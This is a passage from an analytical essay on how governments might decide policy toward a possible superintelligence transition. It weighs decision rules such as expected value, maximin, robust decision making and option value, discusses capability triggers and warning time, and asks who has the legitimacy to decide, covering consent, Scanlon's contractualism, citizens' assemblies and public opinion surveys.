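Doing nothing is best when *q*, the chance of an early transition, is below about 5%. Restricting is best when *q* is above about 65%, and preparing is best in between. People can therefore disagree widely about the date and still choose the same policy. Someone who gives an early transition a 10% chance and someone who gives it 60% should both prepare.

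The result depends much more on the size of the losses. If all three early losses were 100 times as large, perhaps because the government counted future generations, restricting would be best whenever the chance of an early transition was above 2% (own arithmetic). The dispute about whether the transition is likely to come in 2027 or 2050 would then hardly matter to the choice, because almost every forecaster puts the chance of an early transition above 2%. A critic of expected value can object that a guess about the worst outcome then determines the whole choice.

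### Precaution against catastrophe

If nobody can give reliable probabilities, a government might compare only the worst outcomes and choose the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. Philosophers call this rule maximin. It is far too cautious for everyday life, since anyone who followed it would never cross a road. Stephen Gardiner (2006), in *A Core Precautionary Principle*, therefore limits it to cases that meet four conditions:

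1. Decision-makers have no reliable information about the probabilities.
2. They care relatively little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees.
3. The other options could have unacceptable outcomes.
4. The threats under consideration are realistic.

Supporters of a ban can make a good case that superintelligence meets the first and third conditions, and evidence from 2026 helps their case on the fourth. The second condition is the most doubtful. A seriously ill person may care a great deal about treatments that only superintelligence could provide soon, and the argument for acceptance often starts with such patients.

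The rule also doesn't always favour delay. The worst loss in the example is 100 for doing nothing, 45 for restricting and 40 for preparing, so the rule narrowly favours preparing. A ban also has a bad worst case, because it would withhold benefits for decades if the danger turned out to be remote.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein similarly argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a principle against taking risks forbids everything, including regulation, because every policy creates some risk. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), he still supports special measures against catastrophes, and accepts that it can make sense to guard against the worst case when nobody can assign probabilities. But he says regulators must also consider the costs of precautions and the dangers they create. For the transition, this means comparing the risk of extinction from a launch with the risks of war or tyranny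 from enforcing a ban. Someone who finds both unacceptable cannot choose between them using Gardiner's third condition alone.

### Robust decision making

Lempert, Popper and Bankes look for a policy that does reasonably well across many possible futures, instead of the best policy for the most likely future. Analysts use a computer model to create many plausible futures and test each policy in all of them. They then look for the futures in which a promising policy fails, change the policy to deal with those failures, and test it again.

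Their main example was how to balance economic growth and environmental protection over the twenty-first century. Fixed policies did badly in some futures. They got better results from a policy that set a near-term environmental target but let governments relax it if it proved too expensive, because this policy could change as people learned more.

Analysts applying this method to the transition would vary the date, the difficulty of alignment and the behaviour of rival countries. Acceptance would fail in futures where superintelligence comes early and alignment is hard. Delay would fail where algorithms improve too quickly for anyone to enforce it, or where the danger is small and the lost benefits are large. Governance would fail where officials miss the warning signs or cannot act on them. The analysts could then improve each policy, for instance by adding an expiry date to a ban or emergency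 powers to a governance system.

Analysts often compare policies by regret. In the example, the maximum regret is 20 for preparing, 40 for restricting and 80 for doing nothing, so a government that wanted to minimise its maximum regret would prepare.

This rule ignores probabilities even when they are useful. If the chance of an early transition were only 1%, preparing would still have the smallest maximum regret, although doing nothing would have a lower expected loss. The broader method's results also depend on which futures the analysts include. If they add one in which every policy leads to extinction, no policy is robust, and if they leave out a real danger, a fragile policy can look safe.

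Mowshowitz proposes a simpler test of the same kind. He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and says a plan is bad if it needs more time than a 2027 arrival would allow, or if it has no fallback when the transition takes longer. A treaty that takes ten years to negotiate would fail the first part of the test, and an emergency halt that expires after a year would probably fail the second.

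### Option value and irreversible choices

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered a choice between preserving land and developing it. If people preserve it, they can still develop it later, but they cannot restore a wilderness once they have built on it. If they will know more in a few years about how valuable the wilderness is, developing now has an extra disadvantage, because they lose the ability to use that knowledge. Arrow and Fisher showed that this is true even for people who are not averse to risk.

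In the example, if the chance of an early transition is 50%, the best policy without further information is to prepare, with an expected loss of 24. A government that learned the date in time could restrict if the transition was early and do nothing if it was late, for an expected loss of 12.5. Keeping both options open until the date is known could therefore reduce the expected loss by up to 11.5.

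This seems to favour delay, because people can still build superintelligence after waiting, but they probably cannot regain control once they have lost it to a superintelligence. Arrow and Fisher, however, weigh the lost option against the benefits like any other drawback, so an irreversible step can still be justified.

Irreversibility also counts against delay. Someone who dies in the years before a safe launch cannot benefit from it. A world authority with the power to stop AI research everywhere might refuse to give up that power, and an industry that governments had dismantled could take years to rebuild. Sunstein notes that strict regulation can itself irreversibly use up resources. The option value of delay is therefore greatest when the restrictions are easy to lift and people are likely to learn something important while they are in force. It would be almost zero if research also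 stopped and nobody learned anything.

Acceptance, or waiting without restrictions, can also eliminate policy options, because a ban becomes harder to enforce over time.

David Collingridge described the underlying problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, people can change it easily but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples is a British royal commission from the early days of the car, which thought the most serious problem with cars was dust from untarred roads. Decades later people understood the problems of traffic and pollution, but by then they had built their cities around cars.

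Collingridge wanted people to favour decisions whose mistakes they could discover quickly and correct easily. He did not think better forecasts would solve the problem. His approach supports small steps and flexible rules for most uses of AI. It gives less support to building superintelligence, since a mistake there might be impossible to correct, and it also counts against a permanent ban that is hard to repeal.

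### Which signals, and how much warning

A trigger-based policy is meant to avoid Collingridge's dilemma by settling the response before anyone knows the date. Officials agree on a signal, who will measure it, and what happens when it appears. Examples include capability thresholds in company policies and laws, and Bostrom's model, in which the launch date depends on safety tests.

The most direct signal is how much AI speeds up AI research, because that speedup would drive an intelligence explosion. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) urges policymakers to get a clearer view of this automation and to develop ways of constraining an explosion. Policymakers now depend heavily on the companies for data, which the companies have commercial reasons to keep secret. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said that publishing exactly what drives the acceleration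 would risk helping others go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That is a reasonable concern about publication, but a company could still show the evidence to a regulator in confidence.

Serious incidents are easier for the public to understand. The break-in at Hugging Face changed more minds than most benchmarks have. But an incident is a poor main trigger, because the first serious one could itself be a catastrophe, and whether a smaller one happens before then is partly luck.

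How much warning officials get depends on where they set the trigger. In the AI Futures Project's August 2026 update, Kokotajlo's median estimate was that AI made programmers at the leading companies twice as fast. He expected the gain over normal speed to double every five months, and thought companies would reach an Automated Coder when programmers were about 20 times as fast as normal. An Automated Coder is an AI so useful that a company would rather dismiss its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. Staff surveys at Anthropic suggested a doubling time of 3.6 months. The table shows how much time a trigger would leave before the Automated Coder under each assumption (own arithmetic).

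| Trigger: AI makes programmers faster by a factor of | Warning if the gain doubles every 5 months | Warning if it doubles every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21 months | 15 months |
| 5 | 11 months | 8 months |
| 10 | 5 months | 4 months |

Officials would lose some of this time before they knew that the trigger had fired. METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and published its assessment on 5 November, almost three months after it started. With a trigger at a factor of ten, a delay that long could leave a government only a month or two to act, so it would need laws, inspectors and emergency powers already in place.

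They might also disagree about whether the trigger had fired. The AI Futures Project took its lower bound for the speed-up, a factor of 1.04, from a METR study, while Anthropic's staff reported an average factor of four in April 2026. A trigger set at a factor of three would have fired according to the staff but not according to Kokotajlo.

Something similar has already happened with a real threshold in Anthropic's policy, which is research automation that doubles the pace of AI progress. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who concluded from the November report that Anthropic seemed to have crossed it. But METR's range of 1.3 to three includes values below and above a doubling, and METR compared progress with a different period from the one in the policy. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would soon publish its own analysis of whether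 it had crossed the threshold. A company that judges this for itself can spend weeks deciding while the research continues.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. Regulators could respond by starting the restrictions when independent evaluators can no longer rule out a dangerous level of ability. This would give companies a reason to help build better tests, but it could stop a harmless model because nobody had yet written a test for it.

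### If the trigger comes too late

Suppose preparation fails because the signal appears late or officials argue about it for too long. An early transition then causes a loss of 80 instead of 40, while the other losses stay the same.

| Policy | Loss if early | Loss if late | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | 100 | 5 | 80 |
| Preparing, but the trigger fails | 80 | 8 | 60 |
| Restricting now | 20 | 45 | 40 |

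Restricting now has the smallest maximum regret and the smallest worst-case loss, 45. By expected value, preparing is now best only if the chance of an early transition is between about 13% and 38%. The case for waiting for a signal therefore depends on whether the signal will work. Someone who doubts that it will has good reason to want restrictions now, even if she thinks an early transition is fairly unlikely.

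The government would not know in advance whether its preparations would fail. If it averages the two early losses, weighted by probability, preparing keeps the smaller maximum regret as long as the trigger is at least 50% likely to work (own arithmetic). Supporters of governance can improve those odds by rehearsing the response and making it automatic, so that restrictions begin unless legislators vote to stop them. They can also set the trigger lower, which gives more warning but makes false alarms more common.

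### Extra weight for early dates

Preparing mainly for an early transition may make sense even if a late one is more likely. Only people working now can help with a transition in 2028, while one in 2050 would leave more than two decades to learn about it and correct today's mistakes. Owen Cotton-Barratt made a general version of this argument in *Allocating Risk Mitigation Across Time* (2015).

Suppose an early transition has a 20% chance and a late one 80%. A safety programme that starts now would reduce the loss by 30 units if the transition came early. If it came late, the programme would reduce the loss by 5 units, because later governments would do most of the same work. The early case contributes 6 units to the programme's expected benefit and the late case 4, so the early case matters more to the decision even though it is a quarter as likely.

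This is a reason to prepare for an early transition, but it isn't evidence that one will happen. The argument is also weaker for long projects. Training a new generation of safety researchers would do little for a transition in 2028 but could be very valuable for one in 2040, and a government that spent everything on preparing for the next two years would neglect it.

The main objection to acting early is that false alarms reduce public trust. In 1976 the American government feared a deadly influenza pandemic after an outbreak at an army base, and vaccinated more than 40 million people. The pandemic never came, some vaccinated people developed a rare nerve disorder, and officials stopped the programme within months. Critics remembered it for decades as an example of government overreaction.

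Even excellent forecasters will raise false alarms. If officials imposed emergency restrictions whenever the chance of disaster within a year was 20%, and their estimates were accurate, four out of five emergencies would have passed without a disaster even if officials had done nothing. A precaution that works also looks like a false alarm, because the public sees the restrictions but not the disaster they prevented. After two or three such episodes, companies might resist the next halt and voters might stop supporting it, even though it could be needed to prevent a disaster. The AI Futures Project could face a milder form of this problem if 2027 passes uneventfully, because it has warned so prominently about that year.

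Officials can reduce the harm from a false alarm by matching the response to the strength of the evidence. They might respond to weak evidence with more reporting and more frequent tests, to stronger evidence with a short pause in the riskiest research, and order a general halt only if the evidence was very strong. They could also announce in advance which results would show that an alarm was mistaken, and lift the restrictions as soon as those results appeared.

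## Who has the right to decide

Many people object to the race for superintelligence because they think companies have no right to risk everyone's lives without asking, however good the odds. Similarly, a surgeon who operates on an unwilling patient wrongs her even if the operation succeeds.

Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives", according to Eunews' *AI, Europe Must Build the Other Road* (2026). A few weeks later, Sam Altman told Politico that the world should "accept some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits and people's agency. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, replies that nobody elected Altman to make that choice. Altman was explaining why OpenAI's guardrails differ from Anthropic's, so he may not have had extinction in mind. But Austin's objection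 is about who decides, so it applies to smaller harms too.

### Consent to a risk

The argument from consent is that building superintelligence would expose everyone on Earth to a grave risk, and nobody may expose other people to such a risk without their agreement. Most people have not agreed, so the conclusion is that nobody may build it.

The second premise must apply only to grave risks, because drivers and airlines endanger strangers every day. Those risks are small, and most people who bear them also travel. Nobody could avoid the risk from superintelligence by moving away, and extinction would leave nobody to compensate.

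Delay also affects people who never agreed to it. The Dossier's *A Faction of AI Leaders Want to Outsource American Sovereignty* asks whether a man with advanced cancer should lose his treatment because it breaks an international committee's speed limit. Supporters of a ban can answer that he may accept a dangerous drug for himself, but not one that might kill everyone else in the hospital. This answer assumes that causing deaths is worse than failing to prevent them. It is also incomplete, because a government that enforces a ban not only fails to help him but also stops other people from trying.

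Eight billion people cannot all agree on whether to launch a system more intelligent than humans. If both a launch and a ban required unanimous consent, one person could block either. Both would then be forbidden, although one or the other must happen. People therefore need a legitimate way to decide, meaning one whose results they have reason to accept even when they disagree.

### What each person could reasonably reject

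The philosopher T. M. Scanlon holds that an act must be justifiable to each person, even if not everyone actually consents to it. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), he argues that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. A stubborn person therefore can't veto a decision simply by objecting, because her objection must be reasonable when compared with other people's.

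Scanlon compares objections one person at a time and does not add them up. He imagines a technician who is getting painful electric shocks at a television station during a World Cup match. Rescuing him would interrupt the broadcast for 15 minutes. Scanlon thinks the station should rescue him at once, however many people are watching, because no single viewer would lose much. By the same reasoning, cheaper goods and better entertainment for billions of people could not justify a launch that killed anyone.

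Critics, including Elizabeth Ashford, pointed out that this seems to forbid far too much, including air travel. Planes occasionally crash and kill people on the ground, and no passenger's convenience matters as much as a bystander's life. In *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015), Johann Frick proposed judging each person's objection before anyone knows who will be harmed, and reducing it in proportion to the probability of harm. Air travel is then acceptable, because each bystander's risk is tiny. Scanlon moved towards this view in 2013.

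If objections are reduced in this way, a theory that seemed to support the argument from consent could instead require launching superintelligence quickly, for the sake of the sickest. Suppose a launch has a 10% chance of killing everyone but would otherwise cure all disease. Ignoring anything she might gain, a healthy woman with 60 years left can object that launching would lose her six expected years. A dying man has one year left, or 40 if the launch succeeds. Launching gives him an expected 36 years, so he can object that waiting would lose him 35. His objection is almost six times as strong as hers, and having a thousand healthy people for every dying one would not change that.

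Scanlon's theory allows a reply, because the kind of objection matters as well as its size. The dying man needs a rescue, while the woman objects to strangers risking her life to provide it. Few people think a patient could require a healthy stranger to play Russian roulette for him, even at odds that would add years to their combined life expectancy. On this version, a launch is permissible only when the people with the most to lose would also have good reason to accept it. At a risk of 0.01%, the woman would lose about two days of life expectancy and might gain decades, so she could hardly object. The theory then supports a strict limit on the risk and allows a launch once developers meet it.

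### Companies, governments and assemblies

Someone must still judge whether the risk is low enough. Austin thinks any governing body should at least be representative, transparent and accountable. The candidates for this role fall short in different ways.

| Who decides | Whom they answer to | What they can stop | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | Investors, customers and courts | Their own projects | They profit from going ahead |
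| One national government | Its voters, if it holds free elections | Projects on its territory | Foreigners share the risk without a vote |
| The United States and China | American voters and the Chinese Communist Party | Most frontier projects | Most of humanity has no say |
| An international body | Member governments | Whatever its members will enforce | Some governments do not represent their people |
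| A global citizens' assembly | Nobody can vote its members out | Nothing without help from governments | It may lack authority and technical knowledge |

The power to stop development is concentrated. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) puts the American share of the world's AI computing capacity at about 75%, China's at 15% and the European Union's at 5%. The United States and China have only about a fifth of the world's people. Their governments could do more than anyone else to make superintelligence safer, but that does not entitle them to accept the risk for everyone. Their right to stop development is easier to defend, since countries routinely forbid dangerous activities on their own territory.

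Elections do not guarantee that a government follows its voters on AI. Wiblin reports in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that four in five Americans want to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development. President Trump could still veto stricter rules after the Democrats' victory in November.

An international body could include the people whom national elections leave out, but it would usually represent them through their governments. If each country had one vote, Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, would count as much as India. The Dossier also objects that the people who called for a slowdown would probably staff the committee and would have wide discretion over what to restrict. Clear limits and a right of appeal would reduce that discretion but would make it harder to respond quickly to a new danger.

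### Landemore's global assembly

Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, wants ordinary citizens to make such decisions. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), she and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, propose a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of frontier companies and national governments.

Landemore and Tang compare the AI race to a stag hunt, in which hunters can catch a stag only if all of them cooperate. Each would rather share the stag than catch a hare alone, but a hunter who doesn't trust the others will go after a hare. Companies and governments would likewise slow down if they trusted their rivals to do so. Landemore and Tang conclude that everyone needs verification and a witness whom all sides believe. Evaluators who work for a company and judge it by its own risk thresholds could not reassure a rival government.

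Whether the race is a stag hunt depends on how leaders see the danger. If they think losing control would do little harm, as in one case of the model by Roussel and colleagues, each government prefers to race no matter what its rival does, and a trusted witness would not change that preference.

**Choosing the members.** Landemore, Tang and Andrew Sorota argued in Fortune (2023) for choosing citizens at random. One precedent they cited was the Conference on the Future of Europe, which included four panels of 200 randomly selected people. A purely random global assembly of 1,000 would have about 180 Indians, 170 Chinese and 40 Americans. People who accept an invitation may differ from those who refuse, so organisers usually adjust the selection for age, sex and education.

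Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, published a month before the essay with Tang, describes a three-stage process. First, AI companies would use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what AI should do, what it should never do and who should govern it. This could produce a draft AI constitution within months. People would then discuss the draft with one another online. Finally, local and national assemblies, with referendums where possible, would send their conclusions to a global assembly, convened by the United Nations, that could ratify, amend or replace the draft. The August essay does not specify how many seats each country would have. The constitution would set general principles, so someone else would have to turn them into a limit on the speed of AI development.

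No court could enforce the constitution. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which gained influence over decades as governments and campaigners invoked it. The constitution may need to gain influence faster than that. Countries that refused to take part could lose diplomatic credibility, access to joint safety research and preferential supplies of chips. The threat to withhold chips is weakest against the United States, which has most of the world's AI computing capacity.

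National citizens' assemblies have had more influence when someone with legal power acted on their conclusions. In 2017 an Irish assembly recommended ending the country's constitutional ban on abortion, and 66% of voters agreed in a referendum the next year. France held no referendum on its climate convention's proposals, and the government weakened or rejected many of them. There is no worldwide referendum through which voters could adopt a global assembly's recommendations.

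Landemore admits that the first stage would leave out people who do not use chatbots. She also cites an Economist investigation that found the values of 25 models were often more extreme than those of average people in 88 countries. She replies that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women, and later generations corrected them. This defence is weaker for a decision about superintelligence, because people might not get the chance to correct it. The companies would also be collecting opinions about how to restrict their own products.

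Assemblies may be better suited to some questions than to others. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* (2026) suggests that assemblies set limits in advance for officials who must respond quickly, and later review whether those officials acted legitimately. For example, an assembly could decide how much risk justifies a halt and leave evaluators to judge whether a model exceeds that level.

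A permanent Global Citizens' Assembly began in September 2024 with support from Brazil, Ireland, Vanuatu and others, according to Tech Policy Press' *Could a Global Citizens Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race*. None of those three countries hosts a leading frontier AI developer, so the assembly would have to persuade the governments of countries that do.

### What people say in surveys

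Surveys give a faster but cruder picture of what people want. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64% of 2,000 American adults thought developers should not build superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never build it. Only 5% wanted it as quickly as possible. The institute published the Statement on Superintelligence the same month, so it had an interest in the result.

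The answers also show that people use these words loosely. In the same survey, 64% supported an immediate pause until advanced AI is proven safe, and 73% supported "slow, heavily regulated" development. At least 37% must have supported both, although a pause would rule out even slow development.

Public First polled more than 2,000 people in each of six countries for Politico on 13–15 September 2026, starting the day after Amodei's first essay. Respondents chose between pausing AI development, because AI is already good enough, and continuing it for "significant benefits". Support for a pause ranged from 45% in Germany to 51% in Britain, according to Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 48% of the 2,064 Americans chose a pause, 31% chose to continue and 22% did not know.

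CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* describes a survey of 2,051 American adults conducted later the same week. Respondents could choose slower development as well as a full stop, and very few chose a full stop. Austin cites a Wall Street Journal poll in which 63% of Americans favoured a pause to put safeguards in place, but that question also covered the construction of data centres, which many people oppose for other reasons.

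| Survey of Americans | Choice or proposal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | No superhuman AI until proven safe, or never | 64% agree |
| Wall Street Journal, 2026 | Pause AI development and data centre construction to add safeguards | 63% in favour |
| Public First, 2026 | Pause because AI is good enough, or continue for significant benefits | 48% pause, 31% continue |
| CBS News, 2026 | Options include slowing down and stopping | Most want to slow down, very few to stop |

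The surveys used different samples and dates, so wording cannot explain every difference. But Rethink Priorities found a similar effect in 2023, when 51% of Americans supported a pause on AI research under fairly neutral wording, compared with 58–61% in YouGov's versions. Support seems highest when respondents are promised safety and lower when they are told what people would give up. Most Americans clearly want more caution, but these results do not show that most want a ban.

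The best evidence from outside the West is about AI regulation in general. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025. Respondents saw pairs of imaginary proposals and chose one from each pair. The proposals' features varied at random, which shows how much each feature affected the choice. Across the seven countries, people were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal that put safety ahead of innovation, but in China the difference was too small to be statistically significant.

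Respondents in five countries preferred international rules on AI to national ones. Americans had no clear preference, and Chinese respondents preferred national rules. Support for sharing power over AI was therefore weakest in the two countries that have the most of it. However, the proposals concerned AI in workplaces, policing and warfare, and people might answer differently about a system that could kill everyone.

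### Could public support justify going ahead?

The Statement on Superintelligence makes strong public buy-in a condition for lifting a ban. Its supporters therefore seem committed to respecting a public decision to proceed once scientists agree that doing so is safe, since it would be odd for the public's decision to count only when it is a refusal.

There is good reason to require more support for a launch than for a delay. A majority that votes to wait can vote again later, but a failed launch would end all later votes. Suppose 60% of the world voted to launch at a 10% risk of killing everyone. The 40% who voted no, about 3.2 billion people, would face that risk against their will, with 320 million expected deaths among them. Many countries require two-thirds majorities for constitutional changes, and a launch would be far harder to reverse. The drawback of a two-thirds rule is that just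 over a third of voters could keep everyone waiting, including people who will die before the next vote.

Approval also means little if people misunderstand what they are approving. Around half of the Future of Life Institute's respondents expected developers to build advanced AI quickly with minimal safeguards. Someone who supports a carefully tested superintelligence has not agreed to one built that way. A vote would therefore have to be on a particular system, draw on independent evidence about its risks, and include people in every affected country.

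### Consenting for later generations

Succession would also affect people who have not been born. If everyone alive freely chose artificial children, as Shiller recommends, there would be no later humans to object. In *What's Wrong with Human Extinction?* (2017), Elizabeth Finneron-Burns uses Scanlon's theory to argue that preventing people from existing wrongs nobody, because someone who never exists cannot reject a principle. Extinction can still wrong existing people by killing or distressing them. On this view, a generation could agree to be the last without asking later ones. Someone who holds the impersonal view could accept that nobody would be wronged and still think the loss terrible.

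Such agreement is very unlikely. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten Americans consider it extremely or very important for their government to keep AI under human control. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that even Meta's chief AI officer, Alexander Wang, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI.

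If only 1% of people refused, 80 million could go on having children, and those children would grow up in a world that machines controlled. Their parents' generation could not waive the children's objections. Parents make serious decisions for their children, but they are supposed to act in the children's interests, and the children can make their own decisions as adults.

In a 1789 letter to James Madison, Thomas Jefferson applied a similar limit to whole generations. He argued that the earth belongs to the living and that every constitution and law should expire after 19 years, by which time most of the adults who had made it would be dead. A transfer of power to machines would pass his test if people could cancel it after 19 years, but people would then still have the final say, so it would not be succession.
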